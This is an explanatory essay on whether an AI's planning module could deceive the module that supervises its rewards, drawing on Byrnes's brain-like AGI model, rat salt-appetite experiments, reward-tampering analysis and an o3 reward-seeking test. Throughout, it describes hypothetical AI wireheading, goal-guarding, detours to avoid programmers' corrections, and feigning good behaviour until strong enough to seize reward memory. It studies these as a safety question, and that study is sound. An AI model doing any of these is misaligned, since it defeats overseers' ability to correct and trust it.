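# Could an AI's planning module deceive the module that supervises it?

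## What is the hypothesis, and where does it come from?

Some designs for artificial intelligence have two modules, a planner and a supervisor. The planner learns a model of the world from experience, generates plans and chooses among them. The supervisor is simpler and mostly fixed in advance. It sends the planner rewards and other training signals that shape the planner's goals. One influential account of the human brain makes the same division, with the large learning areas as the planner and some smaller, more rigid structures beneath them as the supervisor.

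The hypothesis is that a capable enough planner could escape the supervisor's control. It might hide what it is doing, trigger rewards it has not earned, or avoid experiences that would change its goals. The supervisor controls the planner through the signals that pass between them, and a planner that models the world well may eventually model those signals too.

### How a reward becomes a goal

A reward is a signal from the supervisor that makes the thoughts and actions before it more or less likely to recur. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, gives the example of someone who tries a new food and finds it delicious. The delicious feeling is the supervisor's signal, and it creates a new goal of eating that food again. The person may then use their intelligence to pursue the goal, say by switching to a different grocery store, but they didn't use it to choose the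 goal, which Byrnes finds "a bit creepy".

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, has names for these steps. The value function, V, is the planner's learned estimate of how much reward a thought or situation will lead to. The reward prediction error, δ, is the difference between the reward received, r, and the reward expected. In the simplest case, δ = r − V. Learning then moves the estimate some fraction of the way towards the reward received. Suppose the diner expected the food to rate 2 on some scale and it rates 9, so the error is 7. If the fraction is one half, V rises to 5.5. The second helping then produces an error of 3.5 and the third an error of 1.75, and so on until the error is close to zero and learning effectively stops.

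The standard rule, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), adds the term γV(s′), where s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. This term lets a situation gain value from the one it leads to. For example, the shop that sells the food becomes attractive even though nobody has eaten there.

So the planner chooses by V, its own estimate, while r comes from outside, and the two can diverge. The supervisor is cruder. Byrnes's later series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* describes it as a set of inborn rules. If the senses fit a pattern that usually means energy-dense food, that is good; if they fit the pattern of leaning over a precipice, that is bad; if the body is short of nourishment, the supervisor produces a feeling of hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for finding food. Because each rule tests only for a pattern, anything that produces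 the pattern gets the reward, even if it isn't what the rule evolved to detect.

### The idea before the brain: 2018

The worry began as a general point about AI designs in Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018). He proposed that a design should keep working if the whole system becomes more capable, fail safely if it becomes less capable, and not depend on its subsystems being about equally powerful. He called the last property robustness to relative scale. His example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for faults in them. If only the first part becomes stronger, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses. This can happen even if nobody designed the first part to cheat. If it searches widely enough for plans that pass inspection, some of those it finds will pass only because the checker misses their faults.

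Later that year, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski described the problem more vividly in *Embedded Agency*, a sequence of posts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They describe what they call a straw agent, which has two parts. The epistemic part only tries to hold accurate beliefs, while the instrumental part acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. The instrumental part can therefore improve its score by changing either the world or what the epistemic part believes about the world. Once the instrumental part is capable enough relative to the epistemic part, changing those beliefs may be easier, and it "may decide to try to fool the epistemic subsystem".

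This example is nearly the hypothesis, except that in the hypothesis the deceived part gives rewards instead of keeping beliefs. The agent in the example is invented, and Demski and Garrabrant concede that treating its two parts as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic". But they argue that it is hard to avoid subsystems that work against each other, especially when nobody designed them deliberately. They describe the difficulty as how to ask one part of a system to do something without in effect asking it to convince the rest of the system that it is doing it. Giving that part the whole system's goals would solve this, but it would defeat the purpose of dividing the work, which is to let each part handle a smaller problem.

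### The exchange of April 2020

Two years later, in April 2020, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published an essay about inner alignment in the brain on the discussion forum LessWrong. Inner alignment, as he uses the term, is the match between what a system's rewards favour and what the system is trying to do. He treated the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as the planner and credited it with nearly everything people call intelligent, from rocket ships to culture. He treated the subcortex, the structures beneath it, as the supervisor, and thought its computations were no more remarkable than those of AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

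In this picture, a weak module, the subcortex, directs a strong one, the neocortex, with only limited information about its thoughts. The neocortex stores its concepts in sets of neurons that are effectively random at the fine scale. No gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent "debt" or "spider", so no inborn circuit can be wired to them. The subcortex has to guess at the neocortex's thoughts from outside. Part of its evidence is the neocortex's own output, such as the hormonal and bodily reactions that accompany a thought (Byrnes later gave this job to learned predictors, the assessors). The supervisor's information about the planner therefore depends partly on things the planner controls.

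A reader of the essay commented that the algorithm looked "highly non-robust to relative scale", because a much stronger neocortex could probably find some way to deceive or circumvent the subcortex to get more reward, avoid future updates, or both. The reader would worry about this if anyone built such an algorithm into an AI.

Byrnes agreed entirely. He replied that without careful effort, the default result would be value lock-in. At some point the planner would become clever enough to undermine the supervisor, and whatever goals it had then would become permanent, whether or not they were good. He suggested some possible remedies but was not at all confident in any of them.

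This first statement of the hypothesis is weak support for so large a conclusion. The comment is only a couple of sentences long and is hedged with "probably". Neither side explains how the planner would trick the supervisor, or estimates how much stronger it would have to be. Byrnes also wrote that he was uncertain about everything in the essay under discussion, including the parts that sounded confident.

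He went on to change much of it. A year later he was calling the supervisor the "hypothalamus and brainstem" rather than the "subcortex". He moved almost all the rest of the brain to the learning side, including the cerebellum and the amygdala, and said he had been wrong to put the amygdala with the supervisor. His more recent *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* keeps this arrangement. It centres the reward function on the hypothalamus and brainstem and traces every human desire, including compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to that function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the theory to general readers in much the same terms, with a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets its goals. These changes don't affect the logic of the 2020 comment. If anything, they make the mismatch worse, because the supervisor now has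 less of the brain to work with.

### Steered while running, or found by search

In the summer of 2020, Byrnes distinguished this problem from a better-known one. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, written by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, describes optimisers that arise inside other optimisers. Byrnes defines an optimiser as an algorithm that at least sometimes uses foresight to search over possible actions in pursuit of a goal. In the case Hubinger and colleagues describe, a training process searches through many possible algorithms for one that scores well, and the algorithm it selects is itself an optimiser, possibly with a goal different from the one the search was scoring. They call the selected algorithm a mesa-optimiser.

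Byrnes's alternative is the steered optimiser, in which programmers write the inner algorithm themselves and a second layer monitors and steers it as it learns. The table follows his comparison.

| | Found by search | Steered while running |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer layer does | Runs the inner algorithm for a while, scores it, adjusts it, repeats | Watches the inner algorithm live and sends it rewards or other signals |
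| Where the inner algorithm comes from | The search discovers it | Programmers write it |
| How readable it is without special tools | Opaque throughout | Simple at first, more opaque the more it learns |
| What its goals are | It may have none; if it has some, nobody knows them | It forms goals from the signals, by design, but nobody knows which it holds at a given moment |
| Number of training runs | Probably millions | One very long run, or a few |

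The two can occur together, as they do in humans. Natural selection searched for the design of the whole brain, and on Byrnes's account, the supervisor inside each brain steers the planner throughout life.

In Byrnes's account, developers write the planner by hand but leave its goals to a stream of rewards because they can't write the goals into the code at the start. A system that builds its world-model from scratch has no concept of a paperclip until it has run for some time, so a programmer who wants paperclips has to wait for the concept to form and then reward the system for the right thing. He expects developers to accept this inconvenience because the alternative, searching for an algorithm that learns about the world from nothing, is so slow. Natural selection takes decades to test each human genome, and such a search would face some version of the same delay at every step.

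The hypothesis concerns mainly steered optimisers, because only their planners have a supervisor to deceive while they run. An optimiser found by search can also mislead the process that produced it. MIRI's sequence describes one that works out that it is in training and performs well only so that it will be kept, while watching for signs that training has ended. But the search scores the optimiser's results and then alters its algorithm directly, which the kind of supervisor Byrnes describes can't do. That supervisor works through a few channels that are present from the start. The planner is exposed to those channels for as long as it exists, so it can learn how they behave. The planner also gains an advantage over the supervisor during the run, because it keeps learning while the supervisor, in the simplest designs, doesn't change.

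Under Byrnes's post, a commenter called Pongo suggested that a steered optimiser with the wrong goals has reason to escape its steering as fast as it can, and so might make a clumsy attempt before it was strong enough to succeed. That would at least serve as a warning. Byrnes thought this would be nice but would not count on it, because a system might need a long time to understand what the steering signals are, and by then it might already be competent enough to plan around them skilfully. He added that a system might have no incentive to escape if the steering can produce a planner that accepts being steered. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how such a system would develop, and Byrnes could not think offhand of an existing one to check.

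### Four claims in one

The comment of April 2020 packs several claims into one sentence, and they can be true or false separately.

1. **The planner can set off false reward signals.** It sends the supervisor a signal that draws reward although the condition the reward was meant for does not hold, as if a hungry person at an empty table could produce the signal for a good meal and collect the pleasure.
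2. **The planner can conceal its activity.** It pursues a plan that the supervisor would penalise, and the signals that reach the supervisor give no sign of it.
3. **The planner can block updates to its goals.** It foresees that some experience would lead the supervisor to install a new goal, and arranges not to have the experience. Byrnes's example is a person who declines to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted.
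4. **All three become easier as the planner grows more capable relative to the supervisor.**

The person who refuses the drug shows how different these are. They fake nothing and don't need to hide anything, but their refusal blocks a mechanism that would have worked if they had taken the drug.

The motives differ as well. A planner that manufactures reward seeks the reward itself, whereas for a planner that guards its goals, reward is a danger because it changes goals. The second planner would have no use for false rewards unless it could use them to reinforce the goals it already has. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. The fourth claim needs evidence of its own, because showing that a planner once fooled a supervisor would not establish whether a stronger planner does so more easily, or whether a supervisor that improved alongside it could keep up.

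## How does the supervisor know what the planner is thinking?

All four claims assume that the supervisor receives some information about the planner's thoughts. Without it, the supervisor could still reward what its own sensors detect, such as sugar on the tongue, and the planner could cheat it only by fooling those sensors. But it would always react late. For example, it helps if a person's heart starts racing when someone mentions a spider in the room, but only the planner understands the sentence. An animal therefore does better if its supervisor can react to what the planner expects, which requires a channel between the two.

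### Concepts without labels

The channel is hard to build because no inborn circuit can pick out a learned concept such as "spider" or "debt". Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (last revised May 2026). He pictures the planner's knowledge as a vast list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One of those patterns may represent the spider, but nothing in the entry shows that it does. Anatomy helps only roughly. Visual patterns end up in areas that receive input from the eyes, so a gene can specify the general area but not the particular neurons.

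An engineer would face the same difficulty with an artificial planner that learned from scratch. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes grants that people might decipher any single entry given enough time, but doubts they could keep up with millions of entries while the system keeps learning.

For the brain, all this depends on the premise that the cortex starts out empty, which is contested. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who accept it, and expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, to reject it. If the brain has inborn concepts of food or snakes, genes could wire those straight to the supervisor. They still couldn't do this for a learned concept like debt, so part of the problem would remain.

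### The spider

Byrnes's usual example starts in the midbrain, which has a visual system separate from the visual cortex. He proposes that this system contains a crude detector for small, dark, scuttling things. The detector responds to simple patterns of blobs and movement, so it fires at centipedes but misses a venomous spider that sits still. When it fires, the supervisor turns the eyes and head towards the thing and speeds up the heart.

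So far the supervisor reacts only to its own sensors. A learned predictor called an assessor links it to the planner. The assessor takes input from many of the planner's neurons, whatever they represent, and sends its output to the supervisor. A return line brings it the ground truth, which in this case is whether the supervisor has just set off the spider reaction. At first the assessor's output is useless. Each time the reaction occurs, the assessor adjusts itself so that the planner's activity just beforehand would produce a stronger output next time. After enough encounters with spiders, it responds to the neurons that make up the planner's concept of a spider, though nothing in the assessor labels them that way.

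From then on, the concept alone is enough to raise the assessor's output. If someone says there is a spider behind you, the planner activates the concept, the assessor's output rises, and your heart speeds up even though the detector hasn't detected a spider. The genes could set this up without locating the concept because they only had to lay down the output line, which has the same meaning in every brain.

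Byrnes compares this to a school report card. The subjects are fixed, and so are people's predictors, which include one for goosebumps but none for debt. The teaching assistant who marks the maths papers starts out giving random marks, but improves because a professor corrects the bad ones. The professor's job is easier because it only requires the right answer in hindsight.

A critic of the spider story objected that the assessor should attach the fear to everything in mind, including the person standing nearby and the fabric of one's clothes. Byrnes answered that attention shifts about ten times a second, so fewer things are in mind together than the critic supposed. The reflex that turns the eyes also forces the spider into the planner's thoughts and pushes out whatever daydream was there. He accepts that some fear will spread to other things, and he predicts in his paper that the corner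 of the basement where the spider appeared will become unnerving too.

The spider example is mainly an illustration, and Byrnes conceded in 2020 that he had no good evidence that humans have such a detector. Researchers had shown pictures of spiders to a person with a working midbrain visual system but no visual cortex, and the person did not react. Byrnes suspects that still pictures were the wrong test. He considers the same two-stage arrangement well established in how human infants come to attend to faces and how newly hatched chicks learn whom to follow.

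### One cycle of the current model

Byrnes now describes the exchange between planner and supervisor as a loop that runs with every thought.

1. The planner produces a thought, which may be a perception, a memory or a plan. The senses constrain it: someone at a desk can imagine being on a beach but can't believe it.
2. The assessors score the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each predicts one of the supervisor's signals. One of them is the value function. Others predict bodily reactions such as salivation, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Byrnes calls the full set of scores the scorecard.
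3. The supervisor applies its inborn rules to the scorecard and to its own information about pain, taste, hunger and so on.
4. The supervisor sends hormones and reflex commands to the body, a reward to the planner, and ground truth to each assessor.
5. The planner keeps the thought if the reward is high, and the thought can then control action. If the reward is low, the planner drops the thought and produces another.
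6. The assessors adjust their scores towards the ground truth.

Byrnes calls the reward in step 4 "valence" and admits that it is "some weird mixture of value function and reward function". It is a mixture because the supervisor can set the ground truth, *g*, in two ways. It can defer to an assessor by returning the assessor's own score, *p*, or it can override that score with a figure from its own circuits. The assessor learns from the error, *g* − *p*. If the supervisor defers while the thought stays the same, *g* equals *p*, so the error is zero and the assessor learns nothing.

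Byrnes illustrates this with the psychiatrist David Burns, who treated his own fear of heights by standing at the top of a ladder. Suppose his assessor scored the situation 9 out of 10 for fear. The supervisor deferred to that score, so *g* was also 9, and the assessor didn't change during the fifteen minutes he stood terrified. Then, on Byrnes's reading, an inborn circuit forced his body back to calm, which dropped *g* to 0, and the error of −9 retrained the assessor. Byrnes says this feels like speculation on top of speculation, though he thinks it is right.

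Learning also happens when one thought replaces another. Each new score serves as ground truth for the score just before it, so a prediction can spread backwards from an event to the thoughts that lead to it, much as the term γV(s′) gives a shop some of the value of the food it sells. But this only passes existing predictions along. New evidence about whether a prediction was right comes when the supervisor overrides it, and the supervisor needs its own information to do that.

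### What Byrnes has withdrawn

In the model that prompted the comment about deception in April 2020, the supervisor guessed at the planner's thoughts partly from hormonal and bodily changes, which the planner could cause directly. The planner learned to cause these changes because it got reward whenever the supervisor called for a reaction and found it already under way.

Byrnes has dropped both parts. He marked the reward rule as wrong in June 2021, and he replaced the planner's direct control of hormones with a recommendation that the supervisor can refuse. His essay *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) caught the theory halfway through this change. It offered three ways in which the supervisor might find out that the planner is imagining the taste of salt:

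- The cortex might supply a prediction for any input it receives, including taste.
- The supervisor might reward the planner for sending a signal down a special line whenever it tastes salt.
- A separate predictor might learn to read the planner's neurons.

Byrnes preferred the separate predictor, which became the assessor, and he has since grown more opposed to the idea that the cortex supplies the prediction. He worried that the special line would let the planner collect its reward by signalling whenever it was short of salt, whether or not it was thinking about salt. In 2022 he decided that this objection was weaker than it had seemed, and that rewarding the planner for reporting and training a predictor to read the planner were more alike than he had thought. He has since labelled the whole essay deprecated.

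In the version that the commenter criticised, the planner wrote its own reports and was rewarded for them. In the current version, a separate module writes the reports and learns from its errors, so the planner can affect a report only by changing what it thinks about. This doesn't settle whether the planner has enough influence to exploit the reporting channel.

### Rats that learned to want salt without tasting it

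Byrnes tests his account against an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Twelve female rats learned what to expect from three metal levers. When the first lever came out of the wall, with a sound, a tube then squirted the rat's mouth with salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. The second lever was followed by sugar solution and the third by nothing. The squirts came regardless of what the rats did. The rats soon began nibbling the sugar lever and retreating from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

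After at least fifty such pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with two drugs that cause a strong salt appetite by imitating the brain signals of sodium shortage. None of the rats had been in that state before. The next day the levers came out again, without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they went on ignoring the third. The researchers let them taste the salt only afterwards, and most now seemed to enjoy it. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution since the test day.

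Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active, in the brains of another 21 rats. The salt lever and the salt appetite together raised Fos by 1,700 per cent over normal in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in motivation. The appetite alone raised it less, and in fewer places.

Twelve rats is a small number, but the change was large and nearly all of them showed it. Earlier work supports this result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that drank a sour or bitter solution the first time they were short of sodium, because it had previously been mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any. Byrnes's retellings wrongly say that the rats changed almost instantly after the injection. The test came the next day, and the rats then responded to the lever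 instantly, before they had any chance to learn that salt now tasted good.

### What the salt result shows

The rats' brains must have combined a learned fact, that the lever predicts salt, with an inborn rule that salt is good when sodium is low. If the rats had only learned the lever's value from past rewards, that value would have stayed negative until they had a good experience of salt. An inborn rule alone can't explain the result, because genes contain no information about that lever.

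Byrnes (2024) argues in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that the supervisor receives both a value score and a salt-taste score. Suppose the lever gets a value score of −5 and a salt-taste score of 8, both before and after the injection that lowers the rat's sodium. When sodium is normal, the supervisor defers to the −5. When sodium is low, its rule about salt applies to the 8, so it overrides the −5 and sends a positive reward in response to a taste that the rat only expects.

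Independent evidence suggests that the reward machinery responds to the body's sodium level. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports recordings from dopamine neurons, which help to signal reward. Tasting salt lowered the neurons' activity below baseline in rats with normal sodium, but in depleted rats it produced higher peaks than sugar did. These rats were actually tasting salt, so the recordings don't show whether an expected taste has the same effect.

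Robinson and Berridge have their own explanation, based on incentive salience, which is the pull a cue has on an animal at the moment the animal meets it. Berridge recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that this pull depends on the animal's bodily state as well as on what it has learned. The model by Zhang and colleagues represents the state by a factor, κ. Leaving out later rewards, the pull of the salt lever is *r* + log κ, where *r* is its learned value. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull equals *r*. If *r* is −3, the pull becomes positive once κ exceeds e³, or about 20. Multiplying *r* by κ could not make the pull positive, because κ is positive and *r* is negative.

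This account doesn't need a supervisor that reads a scorecard. But κ can't apply equally to every cue, or the third lever would have become attractive too. Something has to pick out the lever associated with salt, and Robinson and Berridge say the effect requires a sensory memory of saltiness. They disagree with Byrnes about the mechanism, but in both accounts, whatever sets the rat's motivation must receive information about what the rat expects.

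Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish two strategies. A model-free system stores past values and would have kept avoiding the lever. A model-based system predicts which outcome is coming and computes its current value. Dayan and Berridge think the rats used the model-based strategy, but acknowledge that the rats had only unpleasant memories of intense salt, so the new value had to come from somewhere else. Byrnes finds the paper useful but doesn't think it really explains where that value came from.

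One possible answer is that the planner can run the true reward function on imagined situations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, can do this because it has the rules of the game. Byrnes doubts that a brain could, because its reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and several brain regions, which can't all be run on an imagined situation.

In Byrnes's account, too, the planner thinks of salt and the supervisor responds, although the supervisor receives only a handful of scores.

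Two other explanations of the salt result don't need the channel. The first is that an inborn "diet module" that already understood food and bodily needs could link salt to the need for sodium by itself. Byrnes expects someone like Pinker to favour this, and replies partly that he can't imagine how such a module would connect to a learned lever, which is a weak reason to reject it. The second, which Byrnes raises himself, is that the rats' value function may have generalised from ordinary meals, since the rats had probably been slightly low on salt now and then and their feed probably tasted slightly salty. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking. He also ranks experiments of this kind low as evidence about the brain, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The salt result fits his model well, but other models could also explain it.

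### What gets through

A contrasting experiment suggests that the channel is narrow. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. On Byrnes's reading, the supervisor had a rule that drinking is good when thirsty and the planner expected a drink, but no score conveyed that expectation to the supervisor.

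Byrnes suspects that timing explains the difference. The salt arrived at the instant the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that scores for bodily reactions fade when an outcome is more than a few seconds away, while the value score covers outcomes much further ahead. Another of Balleine's results supports this proposal. Rats that had learned to press for food while very hungry still pressed often when full, but they seldom went on to open the flap. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, since some bodily predictions seem to extend further ahead in humans, as when ordering a cake for next week is unpleasant because you feel sick today.

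The supervisor also can't tell which part of a thought earned a good score. Dickinson and a colleague showed something like this in 1983, using a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt door for some rats and the plain-water door for the rest, and the other door opened by itself. When the researchers later made the rats crave salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, even though it had brought only one group any salt. Byrnes thinks just being in the cage raised the salt score, and the supervisor then encouraged whatever the rat was thinking of doing.

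In his model, this blindness is general. The supervisor never receives the plan itself, and the reward depends only on a thought's scores and what the supervisor senses for itself. Two plans with the same scores, in the same circumstances, must therefore get the same reward, however much they differ. A plan to ask a friend for a slice of her cake and a plan to take it while she is out of the room get different rewards only if some assessor responds to the difference. For anything more than a few seconds away, the supervisor depends mainly on the value score, a single number that the assessor has learned from the past.

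## Does the planner have to want to deceive its supervisor?

If no assessor responds to the difference between asking for the cake and taking it, a planner may take it simply because that plan scored well, without any interest in the supervisor. Words like "deceive" and "trick" suggest something more deliberate. Whether the hypothesis requires that depends on where the behaviour comes from.

### Three possible sources

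Suppose a supervisor watches a robot through a camera and rewards it for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's planner might start collecting rewards it hasn't earned because it values reward itself and tidies only to get it. Once it understands what produces the reward signal, it triggers the signal directly, which is called wireheading. Byrnes compares this motive to hedonism in people. A planner can only have this motive if it has some concept of reward and has learned to value it.

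The planner might value something else, such as a tidy room, and know that rewards can change its goals. It might then deceive the supervisor to protect its current goal. This behavior, called goal-guarding, requires the planner to have a goal about the future and to understand how the supervisor's signals would change that goal.

The planner might also want neither. If the robot happens to lift a bag out of the bin and drop it back in, the camera counts the bag twice, and the extra reward makes the robot more likely to do it again. This is accidental exploitation, a Goodhart effect without intent. It can happen whenever the supervisor makes errors and the planner's behaviour varies enough to trigger them.

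The usual technical vocabulary doesn't distinguish the hedonist from the robot with the bag. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition compares two reward functions and leaves out motive, so it applies equally to both cases.

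Results in training may not separate them either. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, divide the possible motives of a trained AI in a similar way:

- "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or something close to it, such as keeping their influence over the AI's behaviour after training.
- "Schemers" want that influence as a means to some long-term goal.
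- "Kludges" are patchworks of narrower motives, such as passing a particular kind of test, that happen to add up to high reward.

In their simplified model of training, the best versions of all three do equally well. After training, schemers can be expected to seek power, while a kludge's behaviour depends on what is in its patchwork.

### When an agent gains by changing its reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyzes which designs give an agent a reason to interfere with its own reward. Its diagrams use arrows to trace paths from the agent's actions, through whatever those actions affect, to the reward. An agent has a reason to bring something about only if it can do so and doing so raises its reward, so the thing must lie on a path from action to reward.

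An ordinary reinforcement learner has two such paths. In the first, the agent does the task and the reward function responds. In the second, a capable agent might alter the reward function itself, which is usually a program on a nearby computer. The agent maximises whatever reward arrives, so its objective doesn't favour the first path over the second. The diagrams can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

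Everitt and colleagues trace one solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent should judge imagined futures by its current reward function. Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and let Θₜ be the reward function in force at that time. An ordinary agent choosing at time *k* maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over future times, whereas Schmidhuber's agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ). This closes the second path, because Θₖ is already fixed when the agent chooses.

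Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Suppose the present function gives +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, and the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. The agent can also flip a switch that makes rocks worth +1. Counting only the final position, its two options come out like this:

| | Leave the switch alone and bring in the diamond | Flip the switch and bring in everything |
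|---|---|---|
| Reward that arrives | +1 | 1 + 2 = +3 |
| Score by the present function | +1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives compares 1 with 3 and flips the switch, while one that judges outcomes by its current reward function compares 1 with −1 and leaves the switch alone.

The second agent has a different problem if the programmers have made a mistake. Suppose its function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond, and the programmers will correct this if the agent passes them. Avoiding them and collecting both rocks is worth 2 by its present function. If it lets them correct the function, it will later bring in the diamond instead, which its present function scores at −1. An agent that foresees this takes a detour around the programmers. The design that removes the motive to tamper for reward can therefore give the agent a motive to avoid correction.

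Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the programmers, so it makes no detour around them, receives the correction and collects the diamond. They don't consider this design better in every case, because the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than keeping it open to correction.

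The argument requires, among other things, that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. More seriously, the argument covers changes to the reward function but not to the information that reaches it. An agent in the grid might tape a picture of a diamond over the camera lens. If the present function depends only on the camera image, it gives that future a high score, so judging by the present function doesn't prevent the tampering.

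To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. They warn that the agent may be able to exploit any beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. Byrnes's supervisor faces much the same risk, since it relies on assessors to interpret the planner's thoughts.

Byrnes's planner also resembles the agent that judges by its present function, because it chooses plans by its value function. A value function that favours tidy rooms will give a low score to a plan to edit the reward function, but one that has come to favour reward will score the same plan highly. Later rewards would normally correct the value function, but as he notes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the correction comes too late if the planner has already edited the reward function. Whether the planner tampers therefore depends largely on what it has already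 learned to value.

### Does training make a planner want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known argument against assuming so. When you go out for pizza with friends, the first bite produces reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Thoughts about reward get stronger only if you were having them, and usually you were thinking about pizza.

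Turner applies this to an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI may eventually learn that the button strengthens whatever it has just been doing. But its decisions have come from thoughts about rubbish, which give it no reason to press the button. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button instead of putting rubbish away. Turner concludes that most goals a system might learn would lead it to avoid wireheading. He suspects this is why most people avoid it too.

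Some learning methods have been proven to end up maximising reward, but Turner thinks the proofs have little bearing on real systems, because they assume that the learner explores enough to find every large reward. Under that assumption, a learning rule could force you to cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore like that, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

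This is a good argument against assuming that the AI will seek reward, but a weaker one against the hypothesis. In a footnote, Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. So although the AI has little reason to seek reward, it has some reason to guard its goals, and either motive could lead the planner to take control of the button.

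The argument also has gaps. Turner later added a note restricting it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning in a model of the world, but Byrnes's planner does plan in one. The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, which prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner accepts that some people care strongly about reward. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

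He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen thoughts about reward that the models already have. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, take reward-seeking much more seriously. Reinforcement learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the world the agent acts on. But when the agent is a program, the memory that stores its rewards is part of that world. They argue that, under mild assumptions, the agent would get the most long-run reward by taking control of that memory and keeping the reward at its maximum forever.

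They compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. The training works until the cub grows into a grizzly that realises it can just take the fish. Similarly, an AI that understood its own training might notice that every past success ended with a high number in a particular memory location. It could get the same result every time by writing the number there itself.

The agent would deceive humans as a means to tampering. They would stop the tampering if they noticed it, so the agent does best by behaving well until it is powerful enough that they can't stop it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a deep understanding of computing and machine learning, especially if the agent had never had a chance to tamper during training and had to predict that tampering would work.

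They are probably right about what a committed reward-maximiser would do, but training need not produce the policy that earns the most reward. During training, the binned rubbish and the high number in memory always occur together, so the rewards can't determine which of them the planner learns to value. The bear example makes the conclusion look more certain than it is, because a bear wants fish before anyone trains it. Turner disputes whether an AI comes to want its reward in that way.

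### A test on a language model

Researchers now have some experimental evidence on this. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI developed a method to test whether a model does what it thinks its grader will score highly. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers during training, so it does part of a supervisor's job.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks in which they had to either keep an explicit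 promise or break it to finish the work.

They tried this on versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 per cent if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

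Accidental exploitation doesn't explain this well. A habit that training had merely reinforced shouldn't change when the model learns a new fact about the grader. The late version seems to have some representation of the grader and to act on it.

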